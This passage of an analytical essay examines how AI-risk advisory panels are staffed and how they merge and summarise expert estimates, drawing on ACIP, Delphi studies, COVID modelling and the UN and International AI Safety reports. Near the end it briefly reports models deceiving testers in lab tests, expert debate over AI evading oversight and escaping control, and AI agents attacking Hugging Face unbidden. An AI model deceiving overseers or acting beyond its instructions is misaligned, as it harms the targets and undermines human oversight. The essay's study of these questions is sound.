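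The council's membership matters more because a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force commissioned it in October 2026 to write a report on AI risks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists the forthcoming report's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". None of the council's 13 members is best known for research on computer security or biological weapons. At least seven run, or helped to build, companies that sell advanced AI or the computers it runs on. The National Academies would probably exclude most of those seven from writing such a report, because a recommendation for stricter controls could directly affect their wealth.

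Four officials lead the task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, so it isn't an expert panel. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, one of the four, Scott Kupor, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Marc Andreessen co-founded that investment firm, so the report's commissioners and its likely authors come from overlapping circles.

### What each remedy costs in knowledge

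A convener can deal with industry ties in several ways, and most of them lose the panel something it would like to know.

| Remedy | What it means for a company researcher | What the panel loses |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | She joins, and the panel publishes her interests | No knowledge, but she can still steer the findings |
| Recusal | She joins, but leaves when the discussion affects her company | Her help with the models she knows best |
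| Hearing her as a witness | She answers questions but isn't a member | Facts that nobody thinks to ask about |
| A cap on industry seats | She can join if there is a seat left | Knowledge of companies without a seat |
| Exclusion | She can't join | Current inside knowledge, unless the panel gets it another way |

Members of the UN's AI panel have to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, but the General Assembly didn't bar people who work for AI companies. Readers who see a disclosed conflict know to be careful, but they can't tell which sentences the conflicted member softened. Disclosure also depends on members being honest. According to Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*, the National Academies started printing conflicts in their reports after it emerged that some members hadn't declared their industry relationships.

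The EU's AI Act requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of every company that provides AI models or systems, and to publish a declaration of their interests. The EU loses less by excluding people with industry ties than most conveners would, because the act lets the European Commission demand documents from companies and test their models. A panel without such powers may have no way to learn what happened inside a company except from people with ties to it.

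Recusal works when one or two members have a conflict of interest. If seven of the 13 members of the president's council recused themselves whenever stricter AI rules came up, only six would remain to discuss the most important part of the report.

A cap on industry members has to apply to working groups as well as the whole panel. Limiting industry to a fifth of the seats would have allowed five company members on the National AI Advisory Committee instead of 12, but all five could still have joined the same six-person group. The convener also has to choose which companies get seats, and those left out may reasonably suspect that their rivals will write advice to suit themselves.

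A panel that assesses risk should usually hear company staff as witnesses rather than appoint them as members. Staff can describe their tests, answer questions and correct factual errors in a draft, while the members decide what to write. The panel should publish those corrections so that readers can see what the companies wanted to change. However, witnesses may say only what their employers allow, and members need to know enough about machine learning to notice an evasive answer. Outside auditors could eventually provide a second account, although an auditor paid by the company also has a conflict of interest. In December 2026 six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to each hire an outside auditor by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

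Former employees are a useful compromise if they have sold their shares and disclose where they worked, though their knowledge soon goes out of date. If only a current employee can fill the role, the National Academies' exception is a sensible model. The Academies can appoint someone with a conflict when they can't find an available person who has the expertise and no conflict. They must then disclose the conflict when the committee forms, on their website and in the final report.

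### The removal of the US vaccine panel

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends which vaccines Americans should get, and many insurers have to pay for those vaccines. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members. He had accused them of being a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*). Aaron Siri, a lawyer who supports the dismissals, argues in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the old members promoted vaccines with little regard for safety and that the new ones brought some balance.

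Kennedy chose the replacements in roughly two days, without the normal outreach or vetting, according to *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health* (Your Local Epidemiologist). The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy ruled that the new committee probably broke the balance rule and blocked 13 of the appointments. He found that only six of the 15 members then serving seemed to have any meaningful experience with vaccines. AJMC (2026) reported his view that a committee of non-experts couldn't represent a fair balance of opinion among the relevant scientists. By that reasoning, a panel whose members disagree with each other still isn't balanced if most of them don't know the subject.

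Murphy also suspended the votes that the new members had taken, including one to weaken the advice on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns. The government appealed against the block on the 13 appointees but not against the suspension of the votes. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, some appeal judges were doubtful about the block, and the chief judge said it was hard to know what harm it was meant to address, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026).

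The ruling didn't reinstate the original 17 members, so the country had no working panel. tdefender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* reported that ACIP hadn't met since December 2025 when the government asked for new nominations in late October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (2026) describes a 63-year-old man with asthma who paid $40 for a new flu vaccine because it lacked an ACIP recommendation.

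### What membership rules can and can't prevent

ACIP's members had fixed terms, but Kennedy ended them early. Fixed terms protect members only if the law also limits the reasons for dismissing them. They offer more protection when members' terms end at different times. If a third of a 15-member panel leaves each year, a new minister can choose five members in the first annual round of appointments and has to wait for the second to appoint a majority. If all the terms end together, a government can empty the panel without dismissing anyone by leaving the seats unfilled.

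Ministers find it harder to appoint unqualified allies when they must choose from a list drawn up by outside nominators. For example, scientific academies could propose three candidates for each seat on an AI panel, with evidence of each candidate's expertise. The minister could still pick the most agreeable of the three or leave the seat empty. Nominators also have their own interests, and a list drawn up by AI companies would shift influence over membership from the minister to the industry.

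Kennedy gave his reasons openly, so a duty to publish reasons wouldn't have stopped him. To be of much use, the duty has to require a specific finding about each member, with evidence and a chance to reply, because an accusation against 17 people at once is very hard to check. If a panel has already published its members' interests, outsiders can compare the accusation with the record, and a court has more to examine than a general claim of bias.

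Courts are also slow. Nine months passed between the dismissals and Murphy's ruling, and the new members voted on vaccines in the meantime. An AI panel's rules could avoid some of this damage, and prevent a gap in advice, by keeping members in place until qualified successors are ready, except in cases of misconduct or a proven conflict of interest.

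## Collecting each expert's judgement before the group merges them

When a chair asks panel members for their estimates in turn, the early answers can sway the later ones. Suppose the question is how likely criminals are to shut down a hospital with AI's help this year, and the first person to speak says 5%. The second had 30% in mind but wasn't sure, so she says 15%. A younger colleague who would also have said 30% decides he must have missed something and says 10%. The panel settles on about 10%, and nobody outside the room learns that two members arrived thinking 30%.

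Early numbers have this effect because people adjust from them instead of making a fresh estimate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists this effect, known as anchoring, among the weaknesses even of expert surveys, where people answer alone. In a group, a junior researcher may also defer to a professor because she needs a reference from him or assumes that he knows better. The largest field gains influence through repetition. On a panel with eight machine learning researchers and two security researchers, everyone may hear the machine learning view four times as often, and it begins to sound well confirmed even though all eight may have taken it from the same few papers.

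A panel can avoid most of this if each member sends the secretariat a written estimate and a reason for it before the discussion. Members can still change their minds afterwards, but the panel has a record of who changed their estimate and in which direction. If everybody moved towards the most senior person's estimate, the secretariat can ask which argument persuaded them. The question also has to be exact. "A serious outage" could mean an hour without email or a week without patient records, and experts who interpret the phrase differently will seem to disagree about the risk even when they don't.

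### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

Researchers have used the Delphi method since the 1960s. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists its principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. A facilitator sends everyone the same question, and each person answers alone, giving reasons. The facilitator then sends back a chart of all the answers and a list of the reasons, without names. Everyone can revise their answer, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Because nobody knows who made which argument, a hospital technician's point can count for as much as a famous professor's. But participants can't question each other directly, and some may move their answers towards the middle only because they have seen the chart.

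The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion among the experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to apply it to AI. Each expert first studies the background material alone, then makes an estimate and writes down the reasoning. The organisers collect the estimates and lead a discussion focused on where the experts disagree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, which may be the same as the first, because the protocol doesn't require consensus. Finally, the organisers combine the second estimates.

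Under the IDEA protocol, experts give four numbers per question: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. This is meant to reduce overconfidence, since people told to give a range they are 90% sure of usually make it too narrow. The organisers can then convert all the ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20%, and she is 50% confident that the truth lies between 10% and 30%. A simple way to get her 80% range is to multiply the distance from her best guess to each end by 80/50, which gives 4% to 36%.

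IDEA takes a lot of expert time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied it to several kinds of attack, including ransomware attacks on smaller firms. The ransomware model alone had ten risk factors, and experts had to estimate each one at five levels of AI ability, so each expert faced 50 questions, or 200 numbers, in a single round. The whole process took weeks or months. A panel that meets four times a year could do this for one or two important questions, but not for everything in its report.

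Roger Cooke's 1991 method gives more weight to experts who have shown that they judge well. The organisers first ask questions whose answers they know and the experts don't, such as how many hospitals reported a ransomware attack in a particular year. Experts answer each question with a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. An expert scores well for accuracy if nine out of ten ranges contain the answer, and badly if only four do. The method also rewards narrow ranges, because a range like "between zero and a million" will contain the answer but is too wide to be useful. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their accuracy is below a minimum standard.

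Suppose three experts put the chance of an outage at 30%, 10% and 2%. A simple average is 14%. If their scores earn them weights of 0.7, 0.3 and zero, the combined estimate is:

0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0 × 2 = 24%

All three methods have a reasonable record on questions whose answers can be checked. Delphi groups have usually been more accurate than ordinary discussions on factual questions and short-range forecasts. In trials of IDEA, many of them in ecology, the second estimates have tended to be better than the first. Cooke's weights have usually beaten a simple average on test questions that researchers held back when setting the weights. *Scalable Delphi* calls such protocols standard in high-stakes fields and cites the US nuclear regulator, though wide use is weaker evidence for a method than accuracy.

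This record provides little evidence about disasters that have never happened. Experts on a Delphi panel may agree because they share a mistake, with no outcome to correct them. Cooke's method needs test questions, and there is no list of past AI catastrophes to draw them from. Short-term forecasts of AI progress could be used instead. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked for the longest software task an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Task length was measured by how long a skilled person needs. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the research organisation METR reported a model that managed 3.1 hours.

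A convener could score members on questions like that within months, but someone who predicts test results well may know nothing about how often criminals attack hospitals. The choice of test questions also affects how much influence each field has. Machine learning researchers will probably earn the highest weights if most of the questions are about model performance, and security researchers will if most are about past break-ins. A panel that uses Cooke's method should therefore draw its test questions from every field the real question involves. For a catastrophe with no close precedent, equal weights are easier to defend.

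### A Delphi study of 272 experts

In the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, Alexander Saeri of MIT and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks. They recruited through email, professional networks, nominations from participants and a self-nomination form. Everyone needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial pieces of research. Of the 826 people who were emailed directly or nominated by other participants, 163 (about 20%) completed the survey.

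The experts answered alone in September 2025. In October they saw charts of everyone's answers, along with the anonymous reasons for them, and could revise their own. They repeated this step in November. For some questions they also received AI-generated summaries of the comments, which a panel on AI risk would want a person to check. Some participants argued with each other through the comments. One complained that the others treated users as innocent victims of toxic content when users often prod the AI into producing it. 214 people finished all three rounds.

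The experts came from 37 countries, but 79% of the 211 whose region the study records were from North America or Europe. Three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa. Nine worked for leading AI companies and 102 for universities. Participants chose their own areas of expertise and could choose several: 163 chose the difficulty of explaining AI decisions, 155 governance failures, 84 weapons and cyberattacks, 66 inequality and jobs, and 34 environmental harm.

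For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once on the assumption that they take "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions. These were the five most severe risks:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Mean chance of catastrophe | Chance with precautions |
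|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order within the table means very little, because only 0.05 points separate the top from the bottom. The probabilities are also hard to interpret, because Saeri and colleagues counted as a catastrophe more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or something as hard to measure as the global collapse of democracy. One expert's 20% could refer mainly to money and another's to deaths. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also worry about it more than their colleagues do. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how uncertain the average is rather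 than the spread of the experts' answers, which could range from almost zero to 80% and still produce an interval that narrow.

How far the experts' views converged depended on the question. They also rated how vulnerable various groups were to each risk. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it (a supplement to the paper gives 50% for the second condition). When the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings reached consensus, compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". The scale may explain part of the gap. If the median is the top score, at least half of the answers must be on it, which isn't true of a score in the middle. However, the top score has only one neighbouring score that counts as within one point, which makes the first condition stricter.

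The researchers set no consensus threshold for severity. They report that typical estimates clustered around "substantial" harm, while experts differed sharply over the chance of a catastrophe. Their main results describe the agreement at the end and don't compare it with the first round, so we can't tell how many experts changed their minds after exchanging reasons. Perhaps few did, since short readings hardly changed the experts' views in Field's survey. Agreement could also have risen without anyone changing their mind, if some of the 58 people who dropped out disagreed with the majority. The data are public, so another team could check.

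Differences between fields are even harder to find, because the study groups expertise by type of risk and experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about. The 34 people who rated environmental harm may differ from the 163 who rated unexplained AI decisions, so the ranking compares groups of experts as well as risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about their own subject. All the experts were also asked to choose the three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 26.8% of them. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it had come 20th in the severity ratings by specialists.

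A panel should ask every member at least a few of the same questions and record each member's field with the answers. It should also separate questions of fact from questions of value. Saeri and colleagues concluded that their experts' disagreement about who was vulnerable was largely factual, so better evidence could reduce it. Disagreement about who was responsible depended on how people assign blame, which more data will not settle.

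### What the median forecast leaves out

In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel when artificial general intelligence would arrive, defined as a system that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert expected it in 2050. A minister is likely to remember that date, but the same experts gave a 25% chance of reaching it by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. All these dates assume that it happens before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by the median date suggests only about a 40% chance by 2050.

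The range from 2039 to 2065 describes the typical expert's own uncertainty, not how much the experts disagreed, because each date is a median of many people's answers. Suppose three experts give ranges of 2029–2033, 2048–2054 and 2080–2095. The median of the early dates is 2048 and the median of the late dates is 2054, so the published range would be six years wide, even though one expert expects AGI very soon and another expects it late in the century.

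A survey of economists that Karger and colleagues published with the institute in March 2026 shows how widely individual experts can disagree. The median economist gave a 38.3% chance to slow AI progress by 2030, but a quarter put it at 16.8% or lower and another quarter at 60% or higher. An official who saw only the median might conclude that economists lean moderately against slow progress, when many think it unlikely and many others think it the most likely outcome.

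People can also change their minds without moving the average much. The institute asked its panel in 2025 and again in 2026 how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. The experts' mean rose only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06, but about a quarter of participants changed their answer by more than a full level. These changes largely cancelled out, since 15% of participants moved up and 11% moved down.

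The wording of such questions also needs care. As worded, the AGI question was about when most panel members would agree that AGI exists, so the answers are forecasts of other people's opinions. According to comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had already revised its account of an earlier question of this type after critics found an error in it.

### How SPI-M-O merged its teams' estimates

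The UK's pandemic modelling group, SPI-M-O, had to merge numbers like these every week. *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* records that the group met at least weekly during 2020 and grew to about 50 modellers. One of its main tasks was to estimate R, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. Infections grow if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below. *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R* (Manley, Park and colleagues, 2024) names contributors from Imperial College London, Warwick, Edinburgh, Lancaster and several other institutions. Each team had its own model, and the teams used different data, including deaths, hospital admissions and positive tests.

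The teams' numbers therefore existed separately before anybody combined them, which is what a panel should want. To merge them, statisticians used meta-analysis, the technique that medical researchers use to combine several trials of a drug. In the version that allows for real differences between teams, each estimate gets this weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (the team's own variance + the variance between teams)

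When SPI-M-O combined its teams' estimates of R, it gave more weight to teams that were more certain of their results. If the teams disagreed widely, the variance between their estimates dominated the weighting, and they all counted about equally. The group discussed the evidence and published a range. For example, its *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* of 30 September 2020, which the co-chairs signed on the group's behalf, put R for the UK between 1.3 and 1.6. Its earlier *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 22 July 2020* advised readers that the true value was most likely towards the middle of the range.

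The case for merging the estimates is strong. *The Good of the Many* (2022), an article from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, points out that a minister can't do much with a dozen values of R. SPI-M-O explained in May 2020 that it didn't rely on one model because all the data sources were uncertain. Manley and colleagues consider R a good summary of where an epidemic is heading, though several of them helped produce the estimates.

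But such a range can be much narrower than the disagreement behind it. Suppose nine teams are each quite sure of their own result, and three say 1.0, three say 1.3 and three say 1.6. The combined estimate is 1.3, with a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 1.5, which excludes six of the nine teams' estimates. A minister who reads "1.1 to 1.5" will think that the epidemic is certainly growing, when a third of the teams believe it is flat and another third believe it is growing fast. He probably wanted to know how uncertain the teams are about the epidemic, but the interval measures only the uncertainty in the average of their models.

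Combining estimates can also delay a warning. In her doctoral thesis, Sherratt (2024) found that combining estimates of R may make outbreaks harder to detect. A likely reason is that positive tests rise within days of new infections while deaths take weeks, so estimates based on deaths can hold the average down when those based on tests have already started to rise. Ackland, Ackland and colleagues (2022) report in *Fitting the reproduction number from UK coronavirus case data* that their method gave results comparable to the consensus, but two weeks sooner. Graeme Ackland also contributed to the consensus, so his team's early signal would have been one of many estimates in it.

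The loss of individual estimates may have done the most harm before the weekly ranges began. In March 2020 SAGE's consensus was that infections were doubling every five to six days. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* reports that on 20 March two separate analyses presented to the modellers put the doubling time at about three days. Over 15 days, cases grow eightfold if they double every five days and 32-fold if they double every three. Estimates had varied widely before then, but those from the most established groups and the most prestigious journals dominated the discussion. The paper comes from the team behind one of the two analyses, so its account may favour them, and British data had been scarce until then. Still, ministers couldn't tell from "five to six days" how much the estimates varied.

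### Twelve estimates and two different panels

An invented example shows how the choice of members can change a panel's answer even when nobody's opinion changes. Twelve experts privately estimate the chance of a serious AI-enabled outage in the next year. Four come from each field:

| Field | Estimates (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 |
| Security research | 20, 25, 35, 40 | 30 |
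| Social science | 5, 8, 12, 15 | 10 |

In order, the estimates are 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 8, 12, 15, 20, 25, 35 and 40%. The median is halfway between the sixth and seventh estimates, (8 + 12) ÷ 2 = 10%, and the mean is 180 ÷ 12 = 15%. Nobody said 10%, and only one person said 15%. The security researchers all gave estimates above both the median and the mean, and the machine learning researchers all gave estimates below both.

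Variance measures how much of the spread comes from the fields. It is the average squared distance from the mean. For all twelve experts, the squared distances from 15 add up to 1,728, and 1,728 ÷ 12 = 144. To find the part that lies between fields, replace each expert's estimate with the mean for their field:

((5 − 15)² + (30 − 15)² + (10 − 15)²) ÷ 3 = (100 + 225 + 25) ÷ 3 ≈ 116.7

Differences between fields therefore account for 81% of the variance (116.7 of 144). The remaining 27.3 comes from disagreement within fields, mostly among the security researchers.

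Now suppose the convener had appointed eight machine learning researchers, two security researchers and two social scientists. Each machine learning estimate appears twice, the security researchers say 25 and 35, and the social scientists say 8 and 12. The fields' means are still 5, 30 and 10. But the estimates in order are now 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6, 8, 8, 8, 12, 25 and 35, so the median is (6 + 8) ÷ 2 = 7%. The mean is:

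(8 × 5 + 2 × 30 + 2 × 10) ÷ 12 = 120 ÷ 12 = 10%

The difference could decide what a government does. Suppose a backup system costs £12 million a year and would prevent £100 million of damage if an outage happened. It is worth buying if the chance of an outage that year is above 12%. A minister who goes by the mean estimate would buy it on the advice of the balanced panel (15%) but not on the advice of the other (10%). The decision would change only because the panel's members did, though the minister would probably think he was responding to the evidence.

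Giving each field equal weight brings the mean back to 15% for both panels, because (5 + 30 + 10) ÷ 3 = 15. This removes the effect of how many experts each field has on the panel, but it assumes that the three fields know the same amount about outages, and nothing in the estimates supports that. The weights also depend on how the convener divides the fields. If she counted economics and sociology separately, social science would get half of the total weight.

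Real panels may look quite different from this one, since Karger and colleagues found most of the disagreement within groups. The middle half of their AI experts put the chance of slow progress between 16.5% and 60%, almost exactly the economists' range. A convener can't know in advance whether experts will disagree mostly within fields or between them, so the panel should record each expert's field and individual estimate.

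### What to publish instead of one number

The panel in the example should publish all twelve estimates, labelled by field but not by name, as a row of dots or a table like the one above. Either takes no more space than a paragraph about the median. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* similarly recommends showing the distribution of all the answers when a survey is too large to print each one. Earlier summaries of the survey it analyses had plotted a random selection of answers.

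The panel should publish the estimates with the exact question, the number of members from each field and the main reasons each group gave. If members revised their estimates after a discussion, the report should include both sets. If a minister still needs one figure, the panel can give the median or mean, provided it says how it weighted the fields and what the answer would be with other weights. In the example, it might give 10% as the median and add that the fields' averages range from 5% to 30%.

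Small fields make anonymity difficult. If a panel has only two security researchers and publishes their estimates as 25% and 35%, their colleagues may well guess who gave which, and a researcher who expects this may give a safer answer. The panel can ask the two for consent to publish, or put the same question to ten more security researchers outside the panel and publish all twelve answers together. The second option takes more work, but it also lets the panel see whether its two members are typical of their field.

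The minister can't tell from these estimates whether 5% or 30% is closer to the truth. Security researchers may have given the 30% because they know how badly most networks are defended, or because they spend their working lives on attacks that succeeded. Machine learning researchers may have given the 5% because they have watched models fail at long tasks, or because they tested last year's models. Both groups may be wrong, and the social scientists' 10% isn't more likely to be right just because it lies between the other two. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts of when AGI will arrive and concludes that each group of experts has different weaknesses and none seems especially reliable.

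Waiting to see what happens would resolve the disagreement slowly. The chance of a year without an outage is 95% if the true annual risk is 5%, and 70% if it is 30%. After one such year, someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should be only 58% confident in the lower one (0.95 ÷ 1.65). The panel can learn more, and sooner, by asking both groups to estimate the number of attempts and the chance of success separately, as in the hospital example. If they agree about the attempts but differ about the chance of success, a test on a realistic copy of a defended network could show which group's estimate is closer.

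## Writing a summary that shows where experts disagree

A panel that collects its members' estimates separately can still leave out their disagreements when it writes its report. Most of what a panel tells a minister is prose, and somebody has to find wording that the members will accept. The result is usually a single-voice summary, a statement in the name of the whole panel that omits who disagreed and how far apart their views were.

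### How a contested claim loses its edge

Suppose the security researchers on the hospital panel want to write that AI will cause serious outages at many hospitals within a year, while the machine learning researchers think it will make little difference. The member drafting the summary could drop the question, or soften the claim to "AI may increase the number of outages", which everyone will sign because it is true whether the increase is 1% or 500%. She could also predict a "moderate increase", although nobody on the panel expects one.

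Any of these wordings will get the draft through the meeting without anyone lying, but the minister can't tell from it that some of his advisers would have told him to buy backup systems at once and others not to bother.

### What the UN panel could agree on

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its mandate is to document scientific "consensus and disagreements". The panel commits to less in the disclaimer at the front of its July 2026 report, where it calls the report a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous" rather than "unilateral".

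The disclaimer lets members disown any sentence without saying which one. If the report contains 100 findings and four of the 40 members object to each, readers can't see any of those 400 objections. They also can't tell a finding that all 40 members accept from one that barely had enough support to be included.

At the report's launch on 1 July, co-chair Maria Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. She said that forty scientists who have to agree don't drift towards the most alarming claim but "build toward the center". The most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, she explained, and what survived was "the minimum we all agree on". Her account is candid about how a single-voice summary comes about, but it is hard to reconcile with the disclaimer, because a minimum that everyone agreed on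 wouldn't need one.

By using the word "floor", Ressa also assumes that negotiation removes only alarming claims, but it can remove reassuring ones too. At the same briefing, Bengio said that some researchers think AI progress has reached a plateau, though he saw no evidence for this, while others expect the exponential trend to continue. He wanted governments to prepare for either. The report's section on future trajectories doesn't describe this disagreement. It mentions shortages of energy and good data, then describes a single sequence from larger models in the short term to self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration" in the long term.

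Only two passages in the body of the report state outright that experts disagree. One is in a box about deepfakes and elections, where the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that some experts link recent cases to AI-enabled interference and others contest this. The panel doesn't say who these experts are or what evidence divides them. The other is a footnote about the forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected, which explains that the experts disagree mostly about how labour markets will absorb AI rather than whether AI will advance. Finance ministers need to know this, but few are likely to read it in a footnote.

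The economics chapter does better when it compares forecasts. At the low end, AI adds less than 1% to total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. Intermediate forecasts are that GDP will be 5–7% higher over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The panel adds that forecasts differ because economists make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and how much new work it will create.

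The executive summary leaves all of this out and doesn't mention expert disagreement on any subject. In it, the panel writes that economic gains "are not automatic" and depend on investment in skills and institutions. The forecasters with the lowest and highest estimates could probably both agree with that. The panel knew about the disagreement, since Ressa told journalists at the launch that the forecasts differ by an order of magnitude.

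The executive summary also drops qualifications. The economics chapter reports that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that didn't exist in 1940. The executive summary changes this to "over 60%" of jobs, moves the comparison year to 1945, and omits that the figure is for the United States.

Elsewhere, the panel presents a dispute between studies as a finding. It contrasts the fall in employment among young Americans in the most exposed occupations with Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages, and concludes that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. But the two results describe different groups of workers. Bengio and colleagues cite US research that also found no effect on overall employment, and the Danish researchers also found a decline among young workers, though it had little to do with whether their employers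 used AI. The real dispute may therefore be over whether AI caused the decline in either country, and the UN report doesn't mention that dispute.

Accounts of the report simplified its message further. On its web page, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reduces the report to a "central warning" that safeguards can't keep up with AI's capabilities. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, wrote that the report had "urged governments" to cooperate more, although the panel makes no recommendations. A panel can't stop journalists from simplifying, but they are more likely to notice its most important disagreement if it is on the first page.

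### Three editions of the International AI Safety Report

The interim edition of May 2024 reported in its executive summary that some experts expected slow progress in AI, others rapid progress and others extremely rapid progress. It also explained that they disagreed about whether developers can continue to make rapid progress by enlarging and refining current systems, or whether they need new breakthroughs. The edition also included Ireland's objection to the report's tone.

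The January 2025 edition did something similar for loss of control, which means AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Its executive summary said that some experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it fairly unlikely but so serious that it deserved attention.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe only two groups: those who consider such scenarios implausible, and those who consider them likely enough to merit attention given their severity. The second group now combines people who expect a catastrophe with people who only want to take precautions against one. The executive summary states that current systems lack the necessary abilities but are improving, and doesn't mention that experts disagree about what will follow. Bengio and colleagues may only have wanted a shorter text, but a minister who reads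 just the summary learns less about the dispute than he would have in 2025.

The 2026 edition handles jobs much better. Its executive summary reports that some economists expect new jobs to make up for those lost, while others think widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. The chapter traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear. This helps officials because they can watch for evidence on each assumption.

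However, a panel needs to check the reasons it gives for a disagreement. At the UN launch, Bengio said that economists typically reach different conclusions because they have a "different mental picture" of where AI is going. The footnote about Karger and colleagues' survey in his panel's report suggests otherwise. If a government accepted Bengio's explanation, it might pay for better forecasts of AI capabilities when it needed better research on labour markets.

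The AI Safety Report has no regular place for dissent. As chair, Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text, though according to the disclaimer it doesn't necessarily represent his views or those of any other contributor. The published account of the review process leaves out what happens to rejected comments, and under the 2024 principles the writers may note dissent but don't have to. The chair can therefore overrule a stubborn objector instead of softening the text to satisfy them, which is an advantage. But the senior advisers in 2026 included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI is a "normal technology". The two are very unlikely to have agreed with all the same sentences, and readers can't tell where either objected.

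### One passage rewritten

In its July report the UN panel warns that as AI agents gain more freedom to act, the risk of losing control of them "grows significantly", and that current oversight can't manage it. Someone new to the subject would take this as settled. The passage could have read as follows, using only evidence that was available at the time:

> Experts disagree about whether AI systems could permanently escape human control. Some machine learning researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton, think this could lead to human extinction. Others, such as Arvind Narayanan, expect people to keep control with ordinary safeguards. In a small survey published in 2025, AI safety researchers mostly rejected the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics and company staff leaned slightly towards it. The survey did not report the views of security researchers or social scientists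 separately. Experts disagree on three questions: whether AI will become able to evade oversight and carry out long plans, whether it would use those abilities against people's wishes, and whether people will give it access to critical systems such as energy grids. In laboratory tests, models have deceived their testers in simple ways, but they usually failed at something basic or the testers noticed. Tests of how long agents can work without help would provide evidence on the first question. On the second, researchers need to know whether models misbehave outside experiments designed to make them do so.

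The new version is more than twice as long as the original, and a summary has little space. Naming people may also lead readers to judge Hinton and Narayanan instead of their arguments. If the panel had surveyed its own members, it could have given numbers by field and left out the names.

The longer version also makes new evidence easier to interpret. Later that month, it became known that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. An official who had read the longer version could have seen that the incident was relevant to the second point, because the agents had attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. The incident didn't show that they could resist a determined attempt to stop them. From the original passage, she could have concluded only that the risk had grown further.

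### How climate scientists express doubt

Bengio told journalists that the UN panel had kept science apart from policy partly to avoid the "political wrangling" over the summaries of the climate panel, the IPCC. The IPCC is nevertheless much more careful than either AI report about what its words mean. Its guidance to authors, revised in 2010, gives each term for likelihood a range of probabilities. These are the main ones:

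| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

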